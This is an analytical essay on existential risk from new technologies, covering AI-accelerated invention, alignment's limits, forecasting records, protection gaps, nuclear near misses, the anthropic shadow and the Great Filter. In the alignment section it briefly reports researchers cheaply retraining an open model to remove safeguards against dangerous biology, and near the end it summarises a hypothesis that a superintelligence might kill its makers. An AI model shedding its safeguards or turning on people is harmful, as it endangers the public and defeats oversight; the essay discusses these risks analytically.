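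MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI could speed up research. Human research effort grows by at most about 4 per cent a year. In early 2025 they estimated that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because of more efficient models and more chips. If AI and human effort were equal at some point and both trends held, the combined effort would be about 13 times as large a year later. AI that improved its own software could make this growth even faster, and they put the chance that such improvement would be self-reinforcing at roughly even.

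Thirteen times the effort wouldn't produce thirteen times the progress, because experiments take time and a million copies of a researcher with poor judgement may all pursue the same bad idea. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested would have added little to human research, however many there were. The 25-fold figure is therefore a better guide to what happens after AI learns to do open-ended research than to when it will learn to do so.

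If progress did speed up tenfold, people would have a tenth of the time to deal with each new weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century squeezed into a decade. In that decade, the United States would have dropped the first atomic bomb about three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

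Their list of what might arrive includes new pathogens, swarms of insect-sized armed drones, much larger nuclear arsenals, and missile defence good enough to let a state strike first without fearing retaliation. Such a defence would create the safe first strike that Bostrom describes, even though the technology sounds purely defensive. Even a rival's progress towards it could tempt a nuclear power to attack while it still had the chance.

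How much AI helps someone build a weapon depends on what makes that weapon hard to build. The main obstacle to a nuclear bomb is getting fissile material, so an AI that produced another bomb design would make little difference. An AI that found a much easier way to enrich uranium would help a great deal, but someone would still have to build and test the equipment.

AI seems more likely to make biological dangers easier, because knowledge is a larger part of the difficulty there. But the trial with novices showed that people can have good advice and still be far from succeeding in a laboratory. Nobody can check a new pathogen or a self-replicating machine the way they can check a proof, so AI's success at mathematics is a poor measure of how soon it will discover either.

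### Would alignment remove the danger?

Alignment means making an AI do what people intend and refuse what it shouldn't do. Nielsen argues that it would not solve the problem he describes, for three reasons. Deep understanding can be used for good or harm, so a system that can design gene therapies will know a lot about viruses. Other developers, including armed forces and people who object to limits on knowledge, will want systems with fewer restrictions. Finally, people can remove the restrictions. He cites work by Kevin Esvelt's group, which spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology.

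Nielsen compares alignment to making a "safe" match, which would do little good if ordinary matches were still easy to make. People instead prevent fires with fire-resistant materials, alarms, building codes and fire brigades. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures.

He goes further and argues that much alignment work increases the danger. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers developed the method, it made ChatGPT polite enough to sell, and ChatGPT's success drew huge sums into the race to build stronger systems.

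An aligned AI could refuse to help people build dangerous technologies, or decline to develop one that it expected institutions could not handle. People have sometimes seen dangers well in advance, as they did with mirror bacteria, and a more capable system might do so more reliably. But refusal protects everyone only while all capable systems refuse. If open-weight models with removable safeguards are a few months behind, refusal mostly delays the danger by a few months.

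Aligned systems could use the months to build defences. The first developer to reach a dangerous ability could look for the weaknesses it exposes and help fix them before others catch up. This could work well for software, where a company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day. It would help less with a disease, since factories, regulators and hospitals would need much longer to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence could solve many problems, but note that some problems would arrive before it did and some solutions would take too long to put in place afterwards.

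Nielsen's stronger claim, that alignment work raises the total risk, depends on amounts that nobody knows. Suppose that without such work the chance of losing control is 10 per cent and the chance of catastrophe from other AI-discovered technologies is 5 per cent. If alignment work cuts the first to 2 per cent and, by speeding up development, raises the second to 8 per cent, the total risk falls. If it cuts the first only to 8 per cent and raises the second to 10 per cent, the total risk rises. Developers might also have found some cruder way to make their products acceptable without alignment work, in which case the work caused less of the acceleration than he supposes.

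He is more convincing on the narrower point that controlling AI does not guarantee safety from what it makes possible. He doesn't want uncontrolled systems either, but he treats alignment as one part of a larger problem and admits he has no full programme for solving the rest. His main advice is to build defences and institutions outside the AI companies.

### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that a century of change will arrive in a few years. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable the models are. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs much faster but each drug still needs years of trials.

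Such delays have happened before. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes can kill, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. If they are right, the figures on research effort overstate how fast new technologies of any kind will arrive.

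Their argument applies better to hospitals and offices than to weapons. A terrorist group doesn't run clinical trials or wait for a regulator, and an army in an arms race may shorten its testing. Physical limits, such as scarce materials, equipment and practised skill, do constrain attackers. Institutions help maintain some of those limits, for instance by guarding plutonium or screening DNA orders, but their slowness doesn't itself provide protection.

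Slow institutions may make matters worse, because protective measures usually depend on them. An AI might design a better air filter in an afternoon, but fitting one in every school could still take years. Kapoor and colleagues recognise this problem. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they consider alignment and limits on access only part of the answer, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Nielsen expects far more from AI than they do, but he also thinks the work most lacking is outside the models.

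## Do dangerous technologies arrive before protective ones?

People have published predictions about future inventions for more than a century, and several researchers have checked which ones came true. Their results give some idea of which kinds of technology arrive when predicted, and so of whether protective technologies are likely to arrive before dangerous ones.

### Which predictions came true

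In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade every item. The experts judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts accurate, as Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. They judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication accurate.

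The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The four lowest-rated included long human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and a cheap, reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles. Those missiles, the deadliest weapon of the time, already existed in 1967, and nearly 60 years later nobody has a cheap defence against a large attack.

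Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts, which Muehlhauser takes as a sign of huge overconfidence. The economist John Kay (1998) noted in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone extending the 1966 trends in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only field in which they would have expected too little.

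Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, describes a check of the non-fiction predictions that three science fiction writers made. Nearly all the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead. The programmer Dan Luu graded professional futurists much more harshly.

| Forecaster | Judged correct |
|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, computers and communication | about 80% |
| Kahn and Wiener, all 100 forecasts | about 45% |
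| Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke | about half each |
| Robert Heinlein | about 35% |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | 3% |

These percentages depend heavily on the judge. An admirer of Kurzweil claimed 86 per cent for the same list on which Luu found 7 per cent. A reader of Karnofsky's post complained that the scorers had marked Heinlein wrong for predicting in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than 50 years, even though Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. Albright's comparison between fields is more reliable because the same panel graded all of them, although vaguer wording could have made some fields look better.

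It is also unclear whether experts predict better than other people. Wise (1976) found in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* that fewer than half of the American predictions from that period had come true or were coming true, and that specialists did no better in their own fields. Luu concluded that deep knowledge of a field helps a great deal, but picked the successful forecasters from memory.

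Spaceflight began early and then stalled. In 1969, the year of the first Moon landing, a group chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed sending people to Mars before the end of the century. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but no fusion plant sells electricity yet. The molecular assemblers Drexler proposed in 1986 still don't exist. These cases fit the impression in *Futurism's Track Record* that futurists are fairly good at judging what is feasible but expect it too soon.

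### Why some technologies come late

Trial and error is much faster in some fields than in others. If each attempt makes a technology 5 per cent better, monthly attempts improve it about 350-fold in ten years, while yearly attempts improve it by only 63 per cent. A programmer can test a change in minutes, but a drug company may need years to learn whether a drug prolongs life. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu points out that it was then rising by about 0.3 years a year worldwide, with no sign of the acceleration Kurzweil expected.

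Large equipment slows trial and error. ITER, an international fusion experiment in France, was proposed in 1985 and is not due to run on its full fuel mixture until 2039, so a physicist may see only one attempt in a career. Scarce materials can cause further delay. Tritium, one of ITER's fuels, is so rare that a commercial fusion plant would have to make its own.

Demand determines how many attempts people pay for. Kay gives the example of automated grocery shops, which were technically feasible but people didn't want them. Spaceflight had few customers other than governments for decades. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, calculated in 2018 that launching a kilogram into orbit cost an average of $18,500 between 1970 and 2000. By 2018, SpaceX, which sells launches to companies as well as governments, had cut the cost to about $2,700.

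A government at war, if frightened enough, can overcome most of these disadvantages and develop a technology early that would otherwise have come slowly. The Manhattan Project needed huge plants and a scarce material, and its product had no commercial market, but it succeeded within a few years.

Weapons often have an advantage over protections on these measures. An attacker can work on a small scale and needs to succeed only once, while a protection usually has to work across a whole society. A settlement on Mars has almost every disadvantage. It would need enormous equipment, it has no obvious customers, and good launch opportunities come only every 26 months. Protections that rely mainly on computing, such as screening DNA orders, should arrive much sooner.

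### Is the order fixed?

People often invent the same thing independently, which suggests that the order of inventions may be partly fixed. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. Secrecy doesn't prevent independent invention. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way to encrypt messages using a key that anyone could see. GCHQ kept the method secret, but three researchers at MIT worked out essentially the same one four years later. Bostrom notes that spies helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb, but that it would have succeeded without them within another year or two.

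This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of these inventors had read the same books and used similar tools. It shows that an invention tends to follow soon after its ingredients become available, but the ingredients might have come in a different order. Isolated societies provide a better test, and the technologies they developed did differ. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but, as far as anyone knows, never built carts. The Inca ran a large empire without a written script.

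In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture. He suggests that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. They would gain even a neglected capability by an indirect route, or once general progress made it easy enough to need only a tiny effort. He says the conjecture could be false if a technology were physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort, or if people could develop it but never did.

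Nielsen believes people will invent almost none of the possible technologies, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. He accepts that invention may be close to inevitable for simple technologies, but not for elaborate ones. In his earlier notes, he argued that many powerful technologies will stay undiscovered no matter how much intelligence or computing power people apply.

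Both could be right, because Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities and Nielsen's argument is about designs. If one in a billion of the roughly $10^{60}$ arrangements of 200 two-state parts could do a certain job, there would be $10^{51}$ working designs. People would never try most of them, but they would need only one. Nielsen's argument rules out a capability only if the designs that provide it are extremely rare and nothing guides the search towards them. It also offers little reassurance about easy black balls, because he expects people to find simple technologies.

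Even if people eventually invent everything important, the order could vary. Bostrom imagines elastic bands between some of the balls in his urn, so that pulling one out drags others along. For example, the rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was a modified version of a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead. A civilisation would therefore find it hard to settle space well before it had long-range missiles. But where two technologies don't depend on each other, the protective one can come first. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, about 200 years before anyone could build a virus from its genetic sequence.

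### The protection gap

The protection gap is the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and of an adequate protection against it. If the hazard rate during the gap is a constant $h$ per year, the chance of surviving a gap of $g$ years is

$$S = e^{-hg}.$$

With a hazard of 1 per cent a year, a civilisation has a 61 per cent chance of surviving a 50-year gap and a 90 per cent chance of surviving a 10-year gap. At 5 per cent a year, the chances are 8 per cent and 61 per cent. The chance of survival depends only on the product of the hazard $h$ and the gap $g$, so halving the gap helps as much as halving the hazard.

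A few weeks' difference in when a technology arrives can matter a lot. Scientists sometimes say that if they don't develop a technology, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that their work presumably brings the discovery forward, since otherwise it would be a waste of time. If a dangerous technology arrives 10 years before the protective one, and the risk of catastrophe during that gap is 1 per cent a year, shortening the gap by one month raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 0.075 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion people, that saves about 900,000 lives on average.

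The formula assumes that the protection works completely once it arrives. If it instead only cuts a 1 per cent annual hazard to 0.1 per cent after ten years, the chance of surviving those ten years and the next 500 is 55 per cent. Some gaps may never close. Bostrom suggests that there may be no technology that can protect people from nuclear explosions, in which case a world with easy nukes would stay vulnerable unless it lost the ability to make them.

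Ignorance of the danger can account for most of the gap between a dangerous technology and protection against it. Chemists developed CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and aerosols, in 1928. In 1974 two other chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, 59 years after their development, and for the first 46 of those years nobody had identified the danger.

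### Would settlements or refuges come in time?

A settlement in space could protect humanity from many dangers at once, but only if it were self-sufficient. A base that relied on spare parts from Earth would fail soon after Earth's factories stopped.

Nobody has built anything close to a self-sufficient settlement. Astronauts have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but with regular deliveries from Earth. In 1991 eight people began two years inside Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona. Oxygen fell from 21 per cent of the air to about 14 per cent, and the managers had to pump more in. A settlement would also need to make its own medicines, machines and computer chips. If such a settlement is a century away and the hazard is 1 per cent a year until then, civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of lasting long enough to build one.

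Refuges on Earth could be ready much sooner. In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations by how well they might survive an extreme pandemic, with Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top. But Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that specially built refuges would add little in most catastrophes, partly because submarines, bunkers and isolated communities already exist. Ordinary buildings could also become safer. Nielsen writes, crediting Carl Shulman, that high-containment laboratory space costs within a small multiple of San Francisco property. A rich society could therefore afford to protect many buildings if pandemics became bad enough.

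How much either kind of shelter would help depends on the threat:

| Threat | Refuge on Earth | Self-sufficient settlement in space |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Could survive if nobody attacks it | Could survive if nobody attacks it |
| Engineered pandemic | Could survive if it closes in time | Could survive if no infected traveller arrives |
| Mirror bacteria throughout the soil | Would have to stay sealed indefinitely | Could survive with strict quarantine |
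| Hostile strong AI | Unlikely to survive | Unlikely to survive |
| Empty space shifting to a lower-energy state | No protection | No protection |

Space settlements would therefore add the most protection against something that ruined the Earth's surface for a very long time. They would add little against a hostile AI, which could send messages or spacecraft to a settlement as easily as people could.

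The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space would make catastrophe more likely. He counts long-range missiles as space weapons, because they travel through space, and thinks space technology has already made nuclear war more likely. He points out that anyone who can push asteroids away from the Earth may be able to push them towards it. He expects that settlements on different worlds would grow apart in culture and eventually in biology, and that wars between them would be very destructive and hard to prevent.

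The asteroid argument is somewhat persuasive because natural impacts are so rare. An asteroid a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or about a two-in-a-million chance each year. If the yearly chance of deliberate misuse were higher than that, the ability to move such asteroids would add more danger than it removed. However, steering one into the Earth would probably take years, and other people might notice and stop it.

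Wars between worlds are a more distant worry, since they would require several strong settlements. But powerful rockets and ways of moving asteroids would probably come decades before any settlement could survive alone. This supports Deudney in one respect, because people would face some of the new dangers before they had that protection.

### When defence catches up

Nielsen observes that defences that need a whole society to cooperate develop only as fast as institutions can act. Treaties can take even longer. Bostrom notes that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

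Companies need little prompting to make a product safe when its harm appears quickly and falls on their own customers. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and Nielsen reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years. Companies provide too little safety when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. The makers of a technology that could ruin a civilisation would bear only a tiny share of the harm, so they have much too little commercial reason to prevent it.

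*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models land invasions and cyberattacks as both sides invest more. In both models, extra investment helps the attacker when total investment is low and the defender when it is high. In a land invasion, a small defending army can't guard a long border, so invaders get through the gaps, but a large enough army leaves no gaps.

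A simplified version of the computer case shows how this works. Suppose that a program has ten flaws, and that each side has the same chance $p$ of finding any particular one. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. If the searches are independent, the chance of a successful attack is

$$1 - \left(1 - p(1-p)\right)^{10}.$$

This is about 10 per cent when $p$ is 1 per cent, because the attacker rarely finds anything. It rises to 94 per cent when $p$ is 50 per cent, then falls back to 10 per cent when $p$ is 99 per cent, because the defender has fixed almost everything. So if AI made both sides moderately better at finding flaws, computers could become less safe before they became safer.

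Defence catches up in this example only because the program has a limited number of flaws and the defender can fix each one. Programmers keep adding new flaws to real software, and nobody can quickly update the human immune system. But defenders have another advantage, because a whole society can spend far more than a terrorist group. If the defender found 95 per cent of the flaws and the attacker found 5 per cent, the chance of a successful attack would be only about 2.5 per cent.

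### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the common claim that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He lists guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, and says he has yet to see data showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can't kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that an index of how deadly weapons are rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons were about as deadly per dollar as the AK-47 rifle. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do.

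Kelly's claim goes too far. A lone pilot can now kill more than a hundred people in minutes, and 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 on 11 September 2001. But the increase in how many people an individual or small group can kill is smaller than it might seem, because an arsonist in a crowded building could kill a great many people long before aircraft existed.

Hanson is right that people who claim a trend should show it. His objection is weaker against a sudden jump, such as the one Bostrom imagines with easy nukes. In March 1945 the largest bomb in use held about four tonnes of explosive. Five months later, a single bomb exploded over Hiroshima with the force of about 15,000 tonnes. Nobody could have predicted that from a graph of earlier bombs. But only a state could build the new bomb, so this jump did not give small groups more power.

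### Collapse without a black ball

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that a certain kind of complexity could itself bring down a civilisation, so no single invention would have to be dangerous. The EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* defines the hypothesis as the claim that, if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

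Suppose a society needs 50 separate services, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through the year, and losing any one would be fatal. The society then has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the year. If it depends on 500 such services, its chance falls to 61 per cent. But if each of the 500 has an independent and equally reliable backup, the chance is 99.95 per cent. Complexity is therefore most dangerous when services lack backups, or when one event can disable a service and its backup together.

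Companies have a reason to cut backups, which cost money and usually sit idle. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. This was far from a collapse, and most services were running again within days. Connections can also make societies safer, since a country with a bad harvest can import food. It is unclear whether the world as a whole is becoming more fragile.

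If Manheim is right, no single protective invention would be enough, because the danger comes from how a civilisation's systems depend on each other. Some protections could make the problem worse. A settlement on Mars, for example, would rely on machines for its air and water, and for its first few decades it would have to wait months for any spare part it couldn't make.

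## What do our survival and the silent sky show?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. The period since then is the longest test so far of whether a civilisation can live with a technology that might ruin it. The silent sky, in which we have found no sign of other civilisations, could also be evidence, because others may have faced the same dangers before us.

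### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

If the yearly chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war is $h$, the chance of 81 years without such use is $(1-h)^{81}$. That chance is 92 per cent for a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, 44 per cent for a risk of 1 per cent, and less than 2 per cent for a risk of 5 per cent.

The record is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk as high as 5 per cent, but it does little to distinguish 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent. Someone who started out thinking all three risks equally likely should now give 5 per cent a probability of about one in 90, 1 per cent about a third, and 0.1 per cent about two thirds. The difference between the two lower risks matters because, over the next century, a yearly risk of 1 per cent means a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war, while 0.1 per cent means about 10 per cent.

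The record also gives only an average risk. The risk was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 than in most months since. Only a few governments have ever controlled nuclear weapons, so their restraint is a poor guide to what would happen with a weapon that thousands of people could make.

### The anthropic shadow

Observers will always find that their species has survived, even if extinction was very likely, because an extinct species has no observers. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate the risk of the worst disasters.

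Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in some period, and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have the eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with people on them, and only 50 of these, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. An estimate based on the survivors' records would therefore be too low by a factor of 5.5.

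In general, let $P$ be the chance of the disaster and $Q$ the chance of surviving it. The true chance is higher than the frequency among survivors by a factor of

$$\frac{1-P+PQ}{Q}.$$

If people always survive, $Q$ and the factor are both 1, and there is no bias. As $Q$ approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that history can give no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

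The same reasoning applies to nuclear war, but with much less force. Suppose that the yearly risk was 5 per cent, and imagine many worlds like ours, each with at most one nuclear war. The share of inhabited worlds with 81 peaceful years behind them depends on how often such a war leaves survivors:

| Chance that a war leaves survivors | Inhabited worlds with 81 years of peace |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% |
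| 90% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 0% | 100% |

A nuclear war would very probably leave survivors, so a risk of 5 per cent is still hard to reconcile with our peaceful record. If nuclear war always killed everyone, that record would not be evidence about the risk, because every inhabited world would have one.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the correction is a mistake even for extinction, because it leaves out the fact that survival is itself evidence of low risk. Suppose that a planet's inhabitants have a 10 per cent chance of surviving any eruption, and that they find one eruption in the past 11 periods. The chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in 11. Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is one in two, which is the effect that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom described.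 But the inhabitants are about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance is one in 11. Survival and the record together favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1.

Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and faces no danger of extinction. Both know Earth's full history. Jill would have survived an eruption that killed everyone on Earth, so she can treat Earth's long survival as ordinary evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts, and Thomas argues he should draw the same conclusion.

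Philosophers disagree about whether we should reason as if we were random picks from all the observers who exist anywhere. If we do, the existence of survivors is weak evidence of safety, because with enough planets some observers will exist however deadly the eruptions are. Thomas expects disagreement here, but he thinks ordinary reasoning about chance shouldn't have to depend on how many observers there are.

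The dispute hardly matters for nuclear war, because the shadow's effect is small even if Thomas is wrong. It matters more for disasters that would leave no survivors. Tegmark and Bostrom, who found the gap in the safety case for colliders, allowed for the shadow when they estimated how often nature destroys whole regions of space. They concluded, with 95 per cent confidence, that the typical wait for such an event is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas's method raises that minimum to 4.5 billion years.

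Either result is reassuring about natural risks but doesn't cover new inventions. Our species has survived volcanoes and asteroids for about 200,000 years, but it would have no record of surviving mirror bacteria if a laboratory made the first one.

### Near misses

On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface near Cuba. By some accounts its captain, who could not reach Moscow, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm.

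Such incidents add information to a record that otherwise consists of 81 years without nuclear war, and people survived to report them. But the risk they imply depends on how close each one came to war. Suppose there have been ten serious near misses. If each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the average risk since 1945 was about 1.2 per cent a year, and we had a 35 per cent chance of avoiding war in all ten. If each had a 1 per cent chance, the average risk was only about 0.12 per cent a year. We can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the average chance per incident was below about one in four, because none of the ten led to war.

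People can reasonably read the same incident in opposite ways. If Petrov had reported a real attack, the Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch, and ground radar would soon have shown no missiles. That suggests several safeguards remained. But it was a tense year, and the leaders would have had only minutes to decide. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. Spread over 81 years, that crisis alone would contribute 0.4 to 0.6 per cent a year, although he meant any war, not only nuclear war.

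### The Great Filter

Other civilisations might provide the longer record that we lack, but astronomers have found no sign of any. Hanson (1998) argues in *The Great Filter* that this is surprising. Life on Earth has spread into every place it could, so he expects that some members of any long-lived civilisation would eventually settle other stars, even if most preferred to stay at home, and would visibly change those stars and their planets. Since we see no such changes, something must make it extremely rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. Hanson calls this obstacle the Great Filter.

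The filter could lie in our past, for instance at the origin of life or of complex cells, or ahead of us, between our present stage and settling the stars. Hanson points out that the easier the past steps were, the harder the remaining ones must be. Evidence of alien life would therefore probably be bad news. If scientists found microbes on Mars that had arisen independently of life on Earth, they would have less reason to think that the filter is behind us.

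Even if only a small part of the filter lies ahead of us, our prospects are poor. Hanson counts about a billion trillion stars, none of which has produced a civilisation whose spread we can see. If the chance per star is one in $10^{21}$, and a tenth of those 21 powers of ten lies ahead, our chance of spreading is one in $10^{2.1}$, or less than 1 per cent. *Beware Future Filters*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives the same figure.

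Some evidence suggests that part of the filter is behind us. Hanson imagines having an hour to open five locks by trial and error, when the three hardest would usually take one, ten and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, those three take about 12 to 14 minutes each, because anyone who took much longer on one would have run out of time. So if life had to get through several very unlikely steps, they should be roughly evenly spaced. The fossil record has about five gaps between major changes, each lasting roughly half a billion to two billion years. Hanson admits that changes in the Earth, such as the slow build-up of oxygen, may explain some of this timing.

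Bostrom wrote in 2008 that a technology could be the filter only if nearly all advanced civilisations discovered it and the discovery nearly always led to existential disaster. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), which presents Sotos's model, applies this condition to biotechnology.

If a share $a$ of civilisations discover the technology, and it destroys a share $b$ of those, then a share $1-ab$ survive. For fewer than one in 1,000 to survive, both $a$ and $b$ must be above 99.9 per cent. Uranium rich enough to make bombs much easier to build doesn't meet this condition, because only civilisations on planets with young uranium would have it. Even a technology that every civilisation discovers wouldn't meet it if some civilisations were much more careful than others.

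The disaster also has to be permanent. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) gives the example of Rome, which the Goths captured in 410. Europe eventually recovered, and a setback of a thousand years is short for a civilisation that might last for millions. Even 100 such setbacks would delay its spread by only about 100,000 years.

### Rare life or short lives?

Silence alone can't tell us whether civilisations are rare or short-lived, because the number alive at any time depends on both. Von Hoerner assumed that each of the $N_h$ habitable planets produces a technological civilisation. If only a share $f$ of them do, and each civilisation lasts for $L$ of the $T$ years in which its planet can support life, his formula becomes

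$$N = N_h \times f \times \frac{L}{T}.$$

Suppose the galaxy has a million habitable planets and each can support life for five billion years. If every planet produces one civilisation that lasts 5,000 years, an average of one will exist at any time. If only one planet in 1,000 produces a civilisation, but each lasts five million years, the average is also one. Unless the long-lived civilisations spread, the sky would look much the same to us in both cases.

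In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) used the first set of numbers to derive an upper limit of about 5,000 years. The limit holds only if intelligence is common, and they assume that life starts on every habitable planet and eventually produces an industrial species. This is a bold assumption, since they estimate that about a billion species have lived on Earth, and only one has built an industry. The limit also depends on the number of habitable planets, which is very uncertain. It would be 50,000 years with 100,000 such planets and 500 years with ten million.

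Even if Rahvar and Rouhani's assumptions are right, we might not notice civilisations that lasted longer than 5,000 years. They calculate that two civilisations in the galaxy at the same time could easily miss each other unless they lasted more than about 100,000 years. They stress that their result is a limit and not a prediction. It doesn't suggest that civilisations typically survive for 5,000 years, or that dangerous technologies usually arrive early.

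In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the silence seems puzzling only because people treat guesses about how common life is as known facts. Suppose a star must meet nine conditions to produce a civilisation, each with a one in ten chance. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it had none would be less than one in $10^{43}$. If each chance could instead be anything from zero to 20 per cent, the average would still be 10 per cent, but the probability of an empty galaxy would rise to 21 per cent, because several low values together can make civilisations extremely rare.

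The real uncertainty is much larger, because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord allowed for errors of tens of powers of ten in that rate. They found a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before taking the silence into account. They then checked how different kinds of silence would change these estimates:

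| Evidence included | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median lifetime of a civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 1,000,000 years |
| No civilisation found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 860,000 years |
| None within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% | 450,000 years |
| No galaxies that civilisations have visibly taken over | 66% | 54% | 900,000 years |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 1,000,000 years |

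The silence cuts the estimated lifetime by slightly more than half at most. It lowers the median share of planets with life by a factor of at least seven, and by a factor of about $10^{37}$ in the last row, because the origin of life is far more uncertain than anything else in the calculation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord therefore consider the silence very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

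Their estimate of the uncertainty is a judgement, but the result doesn't depend entirely on it. When they combined other researchers' published estimates, they still found a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The conclusion would change if scientists could pin down the early steps to within seven powers of ten. If life and intelligence turned out to arise easily, the silence would be much stronger evidence that civilisations don't last.

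### Would AI leave a silent sky?

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposes that AI destroys most civilisations within 100 to 200 years after they become detectable. Garrett expects civilisations to develop superintelligent AI before they settle other planets, because software can improve much faster than spacecraft. They would then have nowhere to retreat. AI in weapons might start a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines, or a superintelligence might kill its makers, perhaps with a virus. If civilisations lasted only 100 to 200 years after becoming detectable, the galaxy would contain only one or two of them at a time, even on optimistic assumptions about life.

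This shows only that Garrett's idea is consistent with the silence. He bases civilisations' lifetime on how soon he thinks AI will arrive, so anything else that killed them within 200 years would explain the silence equally well. Long lifetimes would also fit if life were rarer than he assumes.

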